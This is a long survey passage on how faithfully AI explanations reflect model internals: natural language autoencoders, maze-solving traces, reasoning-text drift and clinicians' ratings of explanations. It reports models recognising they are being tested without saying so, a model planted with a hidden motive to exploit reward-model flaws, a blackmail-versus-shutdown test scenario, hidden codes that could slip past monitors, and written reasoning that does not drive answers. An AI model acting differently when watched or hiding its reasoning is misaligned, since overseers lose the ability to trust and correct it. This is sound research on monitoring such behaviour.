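An autoencoder can improve reconstruction without explaining anything by copying the input. Bazzani and Mossing trained a variant that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its explanations quoted 11 tokens in a row from the source on average, compared with 3 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the source, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, while the full variant reached about 0.8.

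### A description that the model never reads

Unlike the chest X-ray classifier's symbol, which came between the image and the diagnosis, a natural language autoencoder's text plays no part in the target model's computation. The target model computes the same output whether or not anyone runs the verbalizer, and only the reconstructor depends on the text. The method therefore resembles the after-the-fact text generators that Boldt and Mortensen set aside.

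Someone who uses the text to explain an output claims both that the activation contains what the text describes and that the model used it to produce the output. Reconstructing the activation from the text provides evidence only for the first claim. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this evidence is weak, because it shows only that the text is sufficient to identify the activation. Text can identify an activation without describing it, just as a passport number identifies its holder without describing them. To support the second claim, researchers have to change the activation and see what happens to the output.

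The text also describes only one layer at one token. Bazzani and Mossing tested the method on models that other researchers had trained to keep a word secret. For six of the words, the standard verbalizer named the secret word more reliably from an earlier layer than from layer 24, the only layer it had learned to describe.

### Is the text a private code?

Since the two networks learn together, they could hide information in the exact wording. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanations and measured how much the FVE fell. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French caused only small drops, which didn't grow during training. Shortening them to two or three sentences or rewriting them to be coherent caused large drops, but both changes remove information. The researchers conclude that there is little evidence of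 a hidden code.

The outside audits agree. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested the pair for Qwen2.5-7B on web text, using a score that is 0 for a reconstruction no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The original explanations scored 0.84. After each change, this much of the score remained:

| Change to the explanation | Share of score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
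| Function words masked | 85% |
| Synonyms substituted | 83% |
| Words shuffled | 37% |
| Content words masked | 4% |

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, expected to find a private dialect but didn't. He had another model reword the explanations and measured how far this moved the activations reconstructed from them. He expressed each movement as a percentage of the distance to the reconstruction produced by a different activation's explanation. The median was 2.1%, although one rewording in twenty moved the reconstruction by more than 25%. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%, which he takes as a sign that any private convention concerns word order. But shuffling would also damage plain English, so this is weak evidence of a convention.

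Paraphrasing can rule out a code that depends on exact wording, but not one that gives phrases false meanings. If "fever" stands for ward B, the reconstructor will probably produce nearly the same vector from "a high temperature", because it is a language model and treats the two phrases alike.

Dingeto found codes of this kind in small models trained on template stories. Each story had a name, a place, an object and so on, so each claim was easy to check. For a story about Mia, a forest and a compass, the verbalizer wrote that Mia was at the market with a mirror, and the reconstruction scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by 0.10 or 0.11, while changing the one correct word, "Mia", lowered it by only 0.01, so the reconstructor was relying on the false words. This happened in all five standard runs. The dependence on false words mostly vanished when Dingeto switched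 to an independent reader, as the pixel-position code did with EVAL-X. These models had closed vocabularies of 6 to 20 words per slot, so the result shows that the training method can produce such codes but doesn't show that Claude's verbalizer uses them. Dingeto found a different problem in the Qwen pair.

### Accurate themes and invented details

The verbalizer can confabulate. For example, given a text on Korean history that ended partway through the name "Joseon", it might name a source or a king that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model extract checkable claims from the explanations and compare them with the input. A substantial share of these claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about a text's theme were true most often, followed by claims about names, then quotations and other specific details.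 Most false claims were still related to the text's subject.

Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, so Anthropic's researchers read explanations for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur. The evidence for this practice comes from claims about the input, which can be checked against the text. Nobody can check in the same way whether a theme such as "the model suspects a trick" is more reliable than a detail.

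Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the explanations with the patterns that sparse autoencoders find in activations. They report strong agreement but say it is hard to measure, because the explanations' claims are often more specific than the patterns. For example, a pattern for Korean history would support an explanation even if it named the wrong king.

Dingeto's audit suggests why the details go wrong. He fitted linear classifiers to the Qwen activations to see what information they held. After correction for chance, the classifiers recovered the gist of a text about 18% of the time but specific facts only about 6%. If the activation doesn't contain the name of the king, the verbalizer can only guess it. Having a judge choose the most truthful of five explanations lowered the share of false claims only from 75% to 69%.

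### How little a false claim costs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. A wrong description should lead to a wrong vector, so they tested whether reconstruction error exposes false claims by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. The difference held on average but was noisy.

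Deleting a claim removes both its topic and its details. To separate the two effects, Dingeto replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative and left the rest of the explanation unchanged. Of 1,517 specific claims in the Qwen explanations, only about 2% changed the score by more than 0.05 when replaced. He treats this as a lower bound because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the test missed specific claims equally often, the true figure would be closer to 7%, which is still low.

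Denamganaï explains the problem by comparing two versions of Lewis's game. Training is a reconstruction game, so the receiver never has to choose between descriptions. A person who uses the text to monitor a model is playing the other version, in which they want to know which of several descriptions is true. He used the reconstructor to judge the descriptions, by checking which one led to a vector closer to the real activation. This test should favor the method, since the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer and the test uses the real activation, which a person reading the text doesn't have.

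An activation's own explanation won all 320 comparisons with an explanation of some other activation. It won only 60.2% of comparisons with a version of itself in which one claim was changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". With 35 conversations, the 95% interval for that rate is 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

The geometry shows why. The reconstruction already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees, and changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to that error. For a move at exactly right angles, the new error $\theta$ satisfies

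$$\cos\theta = \cos 22^\circ \times \cos 1.6^\circ$$

which gives about 22.06 degrees. That matches the average increase of 0.06 degrees that Denamganaï measured for rivals with one false claim. Light paraphrases, which kept every claim, increased the error by 1.78 degrees. By this measure, a true explanation in other words is worse than a false one in nearly the same words.

His test has its own weakness, because it assumes that the original explanation is true, and verbalizers often make false claims. Replacing one false claim with another shouldn't make the explanation any worse, so such cases would pull the result towards 50%. Dingeto's test avoids this problem because it measures whether the score depends on a claim at all, true or false. Together, the two audits are good evidence that readers can learn little about any single detail from a high reconstruction score. This is consistent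 with Anthropic's advice to read for themes, but it means that readers can't use the score to find the details worth believing.

Both audits led to proposals for better training. Denamganaï suggests adding a loss term that rewards explanations for separating true descriptions from false ones. Bazzani and Mossing tried a simpler remedy, using a language model as a judge to check claims against the source text and reward accurate ones. When they did this throughout training, the explanations made fewer false claims, mainly because they became vaguer. Using the judge only for the last 50 rounds made checkable claims substantially more accurate, with little added vagueness. But the judge could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation, and it was instructed neither to reward nor to penalize claims about the inner state of the model being explained.

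Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead. During its training, he added small classifiers that had to predict chosen facts from its activations, which forced the model to keep those facts there. With this change, 44% of the words that a new verbalizer reported for the small language model Pythia-160M were in the text, compared with 6% without it. The method covers only facts chosen in advance, and Dingeto points out that it can verify that an activation stores a fact but not that the model uses it.

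### Editing the text to change the output

Two experiments at Anthropic tested whether the contents of an explanation matter to the output. The first used a couplet whose opening line ends with "grab it". Opus 4.6 normally finishes the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation for the line break before it was already full of rabbits. The researchers intervened as follows:

1. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
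2. They passed the original and the edited text through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two vectors, $\Delta$.
3. They added this difference to the model's activation at the line break and let the model continue:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. At 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. From that strength upwards, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The steering worked about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in a house of a cat.

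A stricter version replaces the activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited text, so all the information has to come from the text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning. The failure on Opus 4.6 may therefore come from using the wrong layer, though the researchers also suggest that the plan could be spread over several tokens or that the reconstruction is too inaccurate.

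Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the added vector might have made that word more likely whatever the model had planned. The second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt included a line of code that gave a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the explanations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting vector at the end of the line of code. Odd answers became more common than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

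Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures a belief the model holds before choosing a number. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may react to it as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the experiment shows that something about reward affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

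The reconstructor is itself a language model, cut off at the layer in question, so the difference between its activations for "penalty" and "reward" might steer the target even if the original explanation was wrong about $h$. Similarly, replacing symbol 7 with 3 changed the diagnosis in the invented hospital even though "fever" was the wrong gloss. A useful control would make the same edit in an unrelated explanation and add that vector instead. If it worked equally well, the steering would not depend on what the verbalizer had written about this activation.

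Some explanations have led researchers to facts they could check independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the answer was in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. This is an impressive result, but we can't tell from a success how often such leads turn up nothing.

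### Does the model suspect a test?

The other way to test an explanation is to change the input and see whether the explanation changes as it should. Anthropic did this for evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises that it is being tested. In one test, Claude finds out that an engineer plans to shut it down and that it could blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but an explanation of its activations contained the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

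To measure this, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response, generated an explanation for each token and had a language model grade the explanations. A response counted as aware if at least one of its 50 explanations referred to a test. The grader agreed with people on 97% of 186 explanations. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive coding, 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on its website.

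A response counts as aware if any of its 50 explanations qualifies, so the measure is sensitive to rare mistakes. If each explanation independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of mentioning a test by accident, $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 5%, of responses would count as aware. The researchers take 4% as their approximate noise floor because they flagged 2 of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic staff, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Noise of that size could explain the rates just above 5%, but not the rate of 26%.

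Besides comparing tests with real use, the researchers added vectors to the model's activations to push it towards or away from the idea of being tested. Its measured awareness of being tested rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven, though several of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

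These results show that the text depends on something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that this need not be the model's belief that it is being tested. The model might encode that a prompt is artificial, or that it has the format of a benchmark, and all the manipulations would change that too. The examples support their objection. One explanation counted as showing awareness because it described a task as having the format of SWE-bench, but a model can represent that format without believing that it is being tested.

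In the blackmail test, suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in the model's output than in the explanations. The researchers attribute this partly to choosing tokens at random, which would rarely pick out the few words that expressed the suspicion. But the explanations for tokens right next to those words didn't mention a test either. The lack of any mention of a test in an explanation is therefore poor evidence that the model is unaware of one.

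### Whose knowledge is it?

It is also unclear whether a mention of SWE-bench comes from the target model. The verbalizer is a copy of the target, so it was trained on text about the same benchmarks. It might recognise a programming problem from traces in the activation and supply the name itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer things that the activation doesn't encode.

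Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, raised this objection against two earlier methods, before natural language autoencoders existed. They call information privileged if it can be found in a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. A verbalizer might instead report what was in the input, which we already have, or what it knows itself. They tested this with questions such as which currency a country uses, and compared the verbalizers with the same language model given only the text:

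| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT (reads the activations of all tokens) | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes (reads one activation) | 38% | 27% |
| No activations, only the text | 64% | 68% |

They also trained a network to recover the input text from Llama's activations. An ordinary copy of Llama that answered from this text again averaged 64%, so a verbalizer could do as well as LIT by recovering the input and answering from the recovered text. In another experiment, they gave the verbalizer and the target different knowledge, and the verbalizer often answered from its own knowledge.

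Anthropic's five tests have the same weakness as these questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all of them, and they use the tests only to compare autoencoders with each other.

Bazzani and Mossing come closest to a direct reply. They collected blog posts, old book excerpts and English essays, and removed any that revealed the writer's age group, period or native language. Then they asked Qwen3-8B for these facts in 32 wordings. For almost every wording, Qwen's answers were more accurate when it was given explanations of a few of its own activations than when it was given the text. The explanations therefore contained information that was missing from Qwen's answers when it was asked directly.

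But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the clues were in the text. Qwen may have recognised them without being able to report them, as the researchers think. Or the verbalizer may have inferred the answer from traces in the activations, which it could have learned to do at the start of its training, from summaries written by another Claude model. Training a copy of Qwen on the same summaries, with text instead of activations as input, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

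The same question arises in Anthropic's auditing game. The researchers used a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to exploit known flaws in the reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. This version of Haiku had learned about the flaws from invented documents about an Oxford study. An automated investigator uncovered the motive in 12–15% of attempts when it had the autoencoder's explanations, and in less than 3% when it didn't. Some explanations named the Oxford study, although the autoencoder's training data never mentioned it. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned about the study and could have recalled it without reading it from the activations.

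Verbalizers trained for a later layer started with the same knowledge but didn't mention reward models, and earlier work had likewise found no such features at later layers. This counts against the idea that the verbalizer was only recalling the documents, because in that case the layer shouldn't matter so much. Whether the verbalizer read the motive from the activation or recalled it from the documents may not matter to an auditor, who learns the motive either way, but it is essential for someone who wants to know what this activation contributed to this answer.

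The most relevant test of whether the text explains an output is whether it helps predict what the model would do if the input were different. Bazzani and Mossing tried this with multiple-choice questions on which Qwen gave a wrong answer that a misleading mark had pointed to. When the mark was removed, Qwen answered correctly in half of the 876 cases and repeated its mistake in the other half. A judge had to use the explanation to tell which cases were which. Neither longer training nor any of their improvements to the method changed the judge's accuracy much. They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information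 about what the model would have done on a different input. If so, even a perfect description of an activation would leave out part of what an explanation needs.

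## Maze-solving models whose written steps need not be valid

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to write out the steps of a search algorithm before solving a maze, and used a program to check every step. These steps are unambiguous, whereas an explanation in English is hard to check because people can disagree about what a sentence means. The model is both sender and receiver, since the steps it writes become part of the input from which it writes the answer.

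### A search written out as text

Each maze is a grid of 30 by 30 cells with walls, a start and a goal. The answer is a plan, a list of moves from start to goal. The standard algorithm A* finds the shortest one by giving each cell $n$ a score:

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here $g$ is the number of moves from the start, and $h$ is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found and a closed list of cells it has explored:

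1. Move the open cell with the lowest score to the closed list.
2. If that cell is the goal, follow the path back to the start and stop.
3. Otherwise, add its free neighbours to the open list and repeat.

The trace records each addition to the open list as "create" and each move to the closed list as "close", followed by the cell's coordinates, $g$ and $h$. If the start is (0, 0), the goal is (2, 0) and a wall fills (1, 0), it begins:

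```
create 0 0 c0 c2
close 0 0 c0 c2
create 0 1 c1 c3
close 0 1 c1 c3
create 1 1 c2 c2
```

The third line means that cell (0, 1) is one move from the start and at least three from the goal. A line that created cell (1, 0) would be an error, because that cell is a wall.

The models were transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with about 380 million parameters and random starting weights. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, its A* trace and its plan, in that order, and the models learned to predict each token from the ones before it. Given a new maze, they write a trace and then a plan. They still have the maze description as input when they write the plan, so information about the maze can reach the plan without going through the trace.

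One model was trained on loop-free mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, and the other on grids with randomly scattered walls. The checking program follows each trace line by line, keeping its own lists of open and closed cells. It rejects the whole trace for a single error, which can be entering a wall, closing a cell that isn't open, never reaching the goal or finding a different path from the one in the plan.

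### Correct plans after invalid traces

On new Wilson mazes, the first model got 79.9% of plans right, and 97.7% of those came with a valid trace. On new grids with scattered walls, the second model got 56.2% right, and 81.1% of those came with a valid trace, so nearly one in five of its correct plans followed an invalid one.

Correct plans were more likely to have invalid traces when the search was longer. Another model trained only on Wilson mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of its correct plans had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, only 51.8% did, and the share of all plans that were correct fell from 67.8% to 16.2%.

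Valmeekam and colleagues' tables imply a strong correlation between valid traces and correct plans, although they describe a "pronounced lack of correlation". Across all five types of test maze, about 98% of the Wilson model's valid traces came with a correct plan, compared with about 3% of its invalid ones. For the other model, the figures are about 97% and 10%. A valid trace was therefore a very good sign that the plan was correct, but part of the correlation is true by definition, since the checker rejects traces that don't match the plan, and a maze that is too hard can lead to both an invalid trace and a wrong plan.

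The check is also strict. If a model gets each operation right with a probability of 0.9996, only 82% of its 500-operation traces will be valid. Some errors, such as a slip in a dead end far from the path, don't matter to the plan, so a model could make one and still take its plan from the trace.

In 8.2% of the Wilson model's answers, the trace broke no rule of A* but the plan differed from the path found in the trace. This is better evidence that the plan can come from something other than the trace.

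### Traces from the wrong maze

The researchers then shuffled the traces among the training mazes. Each example now had a maze, the trace of a search through some other maze, and the correct plan for the first one. These are the percentages of correct plans:

| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
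| Wilson, right traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Scattered walls, right traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Scattered walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Kruskal and depth-first mazes also have no loops, but other algorithms generate them. The caves have open chambers and loops.

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they did about as well as the others on most mazes and far better on caves and scattered walls. Repeating the scattered-wall experiment with different starting weights gave a similar result, 86.8% against 64.9% on mazes of the training type.

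The swapped traces in the training data had nothing to do with the maze, so training did not push the model to put information about the maze into the traces it wrote. Its plans must have come through the bypass. Still, writing traces was associated with an improvement from 10.0% to 83.3% on Wilson mazes.

The experiment doesn't show why. The extra tokens may give the network more computation, because it processes the maze again for each one and can keep partial results in its activations. Or the traces may have taught it something general about grids, such as which coordinates are next to each other. Training a model on swapped traces and then making it answer without a trace would help separate these explanations. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that the traces have to be consistent rather than correct, because in a smaller experiment, models trained on a mix of correct and swapped traces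 did worse than models trained on either kind alone.

In a swapped-trace model, the written search does not produce the plan, although the model may need to write those tokens to do well. A reader would naturally assume that it does, because the output shows a tidy search followed by a correct plan.

This doesn't show that the models trained on the right traces ignored them, because those are different models. A swap test on one of those models after training would show whether it ignored its traces, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

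The researchers also trained the models further with reinforcement learning. On mazes of its own type, the scattered-wall model with the right traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% correct plans, but the share of those correct plans with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The Wilson model's traces stayed about 98% valid as its plans improved. So a model's answers can improve without its traces improving, though the traces don't always get worse.

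### How far the maze result goes

These were small models trained from scratch on one kind of puzzle. The checker accepts only A* traces, so a model that solved mazes by filling in dead ends would fail even if its trace described that method accurately. A valid A* trace also doesn't prove that the network used A* to find its plan.

The most important limit comes from the paper's own appendix. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces written in English:

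| Training | Wilson | Depth-first | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No traces | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Right traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

The paper calls this largely consistent with its main result because the swapped-trace model did far better than the model before fine-tuning. But the swapped-trace model did no better than the model trained without traces, so the irrelevant text no longer helped. On depth-first mazes, the right traces helped considerably, and every correct plan came with a valid trace.

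Valmeekam and colleagues don't claim that such tokens can never have an interpretable meaning, only that they needn't have one. The experiments support that.

### Reasoning text that drifts from English

Large language models trained for reasoning also write a long text before they answer. They too can bypass this text, because the question remains in their input. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. As in the signalling games, this reward does not require the text to keep its ordinary meaning.

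Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tested how reinforcement learning changes the solutions that models write. They trained three small models on school maths problems, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitation of worked solutions. Three other language models then tried to guess the answer from part of each solution, without seeing the problem. Answers were harder to guess from the Llama and Gemma models' solutions after reinforcement learning than after imitation, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen could already solve many of the problems and didn't need to learn a new way of working.

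The drift was mild. In one solution, Llama calculates how many jewels someone has if she has 2 fewer than 25, and writes "2 - 25 = 23". The answer is correct even though the equation is wrong, much as a maze-solving model can produce a correct plan after an invalid trace.

The text did affect the answers. When the researchers replaced a solution with one of similar length for another problem, the probability of the original answer fell by roughly 0.6 for Llama, 0.4 for Gemma and 0.9 for Qwen after reinforcement learning. But the last line of a solution usually contains the final result, so this swap doesn't show whether the earlier steps mattered. In a second test, which partly addresses this problem, the probability of the answer generally rose as the models received more of their own solution. This suggests that the answer wasn't fixed before they began to write.

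Sullivan and Koller also offer a proof that limiting drift limits performance, and conclude that developers may have to accept text that is harder to monitor. The proof doesn't establish that. It defines drift as the divergence between the model's distribution over reasoning and answers, $\pi$, and that of people, $P$:

$$\mathrm{Drift} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{z,y} P(z,y\mid x)\,\log\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\right]$$

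where $x$ is the problem, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time, and a model nearly always writes what those people write. If it makes the others' mistake with a probability of 0.001, the drift is 0.37. At one in a million it is 1.06, and it grows without limit as the mistakes disappear. The text is ordinary English throughout, so drift in this sense can rise only because the model is right more often than people are.

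### Do the unreadable parts matter?

Larger models sometimes produce stranger text. Sullivan and Koller reprint part of GPT-5's reasoning from an evaluation, in which the fragment "Ear illusions" appears between remarks about code. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) studies such passages. According to Sullivan and Koller's summary, removing them made performance considerably worse, so the text was apparently useful to the models even though people couldn't read it.

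Part of that evidence has since fallen apart. DeepSeek's R1 is an open model that various companies run on their own servers, and Jose had used one of these services to ask it 100 hard science questions, three times each. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with a different service. GPT-4o graded the reasoning both times, with higher scores for text that was harder to read:

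| | Original service | Second service |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Wrong answers | 40% | 29% |

The gibberish seems to have come from a faulty installation, not from R1's training. On the questions where the original reasoning was least readable, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the repeat.

Jose replied that the argument was "pretty convincing" and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose still finds the results on whether models use illegible text interesting, and points out that such text could help a model compared with no text, even if readable text would help more. The repeat didn't test this, and it covered only R1. Nostalgebraist reports that OpenAI's o3 does typically lapse into strange language. It remains unclear how much the unreadable passages contribute to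 the answers.

### When the written steps change the answer

The best case for written reasoning comes from hard problems. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in a solution mattered. They cut the solution off before and after the step, had the model finish it 50 times from each point, and compared how often it reached its original answer. They counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the probability of reaching that answer by more than 0.1.

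In one geometry problem, the model checked its work and found a sign error in the position of a point. That step raised the probability of its correct final answer from about 52% to 94%, as one would expect if the step did what its text describes. To confirm this, the researchers could write a different correction into the step and check whether the answer changed to match.

Solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, almost always contained at least one consequential step, while solutions to easy school problems did so less often. Du and colleagues also cite Emmons and colleagues and Von Arx, who found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model cannot perform well without it. That fits the maze results for Qwen3-8B, where the right traces made little difference on Wilson mazes but a large one on depth-first mazes.

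But many answers are nearly settled before the first step. In the smallest model, the correct answer was more likely than not from beginning to end in 24% of solutions without the longer "thinking" mode and in 61% with it. Most of the improvement from thinking mode came from such solutions, not from those in which the model found the answer along the way.

Even when some steps matter, a reader may not be able to tell which. Earlier in the same geometry solution, the model had written a very similar remark about checking for a mistake, but it didn't change the probability. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the steps that mattered, and the models did only somewhat better than a simple baseline. A model trained for this task came close to the best achievable score on solutions with wrong answers but stayed far below it on solutions with right answers.

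## How clinicians judge explanations given in words

GE Research built symbols into medical models partly because doctors distrust models whose logic they can't see. But searches of arXiv, PubMed and the web in December 2026 found no study that asked doctors, or experts in any other field, to judge the messages of an emergent-language system.

In the X-ray and tumour papers, the researchers interpreted the symbols themselves, and Santamaria-Pang and colleagues concede that whole-number symbols are "not particularly intuitive". Radiologists contributed to *Symbolic Semantic Segmentation and Interpretation of COVID-19 Lung Infections* (Chowdhury, Santamaria-Pang and colleagues, 2020), but only by outlining the infected areas that the model had to find. Salahuddin and colleagues nevertheless write in a review that the X-ray and cell symbols correspond to representative information in the images,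 but they cite no test of this with experts. *The clinical implications and interpretability of computational medical imaging*, a later review of brain-tumour imaging, also presents the tumour model as a way to improve interpretability.

Outside medicine, researchers mostly rely on automatic scores. *Cognitively-Inspired Emergent Communication via Knowledge Graphs for Assisting the Visually Impaired* (2025) scores its system's messages on whether each symbol consistently goes with the same concept and whether similar inputs get similar messages. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) presents an algorithm for finding the smallest meaningful parts of messages. Its developers had to check it on human and artificial languages because nobody knows the correct parts for an emergent language.

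The closest evidence comes from studies in which medical experts judged explanations of ordinary image classifiers. Researchers have asked the experts whether an explanation seems right, had them use it to predict the model's answer, and measured whether it improved the experts' own decisions. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Sentences about hip fractures

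In *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence* (2018), Gale, Carneiro and colleagues started with a classifier that detects hip fractures in X-rays about as well as a radiologist. They kept it fixed and trained a second network to write a sentence from the classifier's last activation map.

The original radiology reports were too inconsistent to learn from. A radiologist therefore took less than three hours to label all 4,010 fractures in the data by features such as how far the bone had shifted and whether it had broken into several pieces. The researchers turned these labels into sentences with a fixed structure and a vocabulary of 26 words. Every X-ray without a fracture got the same sentence, "No fracture was identified on this study".

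The same radiologist then checked 200 of the generated sentences. They gave an appropriate location for 90% of the fractures, compared with 99% for the original reports. They gave an appropriate description for 98%, compared with 78% for the original reports, which scored lower mainly because they left the description out. The comparison also favours the generated sentences because the radiologist had chosen the terms that the network learned to use.

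Next, five doctors with three to seven years of experience rated explanations for 30 fractures. The researchers asked them to imagine that each diagnosis came from an unknown and untrusted source, and to score the explanation from 1 (completely unsatisfactory) to 10 (perfect). Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected the output, averaged 4.4. The sentences averaged 7.0, and the two together averaged 8.8.

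These scores measure how satisfied the doctors were. All 30 X-rays showed real fractures, so the test couldn't show whether a good sentence would have led a doctor to accept a false diagnosis. The scores also don't depend on the classifier. If the second network had learned directly from the X-rays and written the same sentences, the doctors would have had no reason to rate them differently.

Gale and colleagues wanted to give doctors the kind of explanation they expect and are satisfied with, though they acknowledge that people's explanations often come after the decision and may not reflect how they made it. They also suggest that the classifier learned features such as displacement while learning to detect fractures. The generated sentences support this, since the second network could describe displacement only if the classifier's activations contained information about it, but a classifier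 can have this information without using it to decide.

A model could use many other things. *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018) trained networks on 17,587 X-rays to predict fractures, five patient traits and 14 facts about the hospital's procedures. It measured success by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The networks identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and whether a doctor had marked the order "priority" with an AUC of 0.79. The AUC for fractures was 0.78 from the image alone and 0.91 with the patient and procedure data added.

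A classifier could therefore get part of its answer from traces of the scanner or of how urgent the order was. This doesn't show that Gale and colleagues' classifier did this, because the two studies used different data and models. But if it did, readers couldn't have learned so from the sentences, which have no slot for the scanner.

### Predicting the AI's diagnosis

Asking experts to predict a model's answers tests explanations against what the model does. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) did this for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*. Their participants were seven radiology residents and one medical student, and their explanations were example images instead of words.

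The AI, called AlbuNet, estimates for each pixel the probability that it shows a pneumothorax. A final step then answers "present" if enough pixels have a high probability. To explain an answer $\Theta$, a program chooses a set $D$ of four training images: one correct "present", one correct "absent", one false alarm and one missed case. It prefers sets that would teach a learner to give the same answer:

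$$P_T(D\mid\Theta) \propto P_L(\Theta\mid D)\,P_T(D)$$

Here $P_T(D)$ is the probability of choosing the set before considering the answer, which is the same for every set of this kind. $P_L(\Theta\mid D)$ is the probability that the learner gives the AI's answer after training on $D$. The learner is a copy of the AI whose final step has been fitted to only the four images in $D$. The program tries 10,000 sets and picks one for which the learner gives the AI's answer with probability close to 1. In effect, the four images show the boundary between what the AI labels "present" and "absent".

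Each participant predicted the AI's answer for eight X-rays:

1. They diagnosed the X-ray themselves.
2. They studied the four examples, each with its saliency map, the true diagnosis and the AI's answer.
3. They saw the saliency map for the X-ray in question and predicted the AI's answer.

They got six of the eight right on average, with individual scores from five to seven. The AI was wrong on four of the eight, so a perfect diagnostician who always expected it to be right would have scored only four. This comparison matters because, according to Folke and colleagues, their earlier study *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* suggests that people given no explanation expect an AI to share their judgement.

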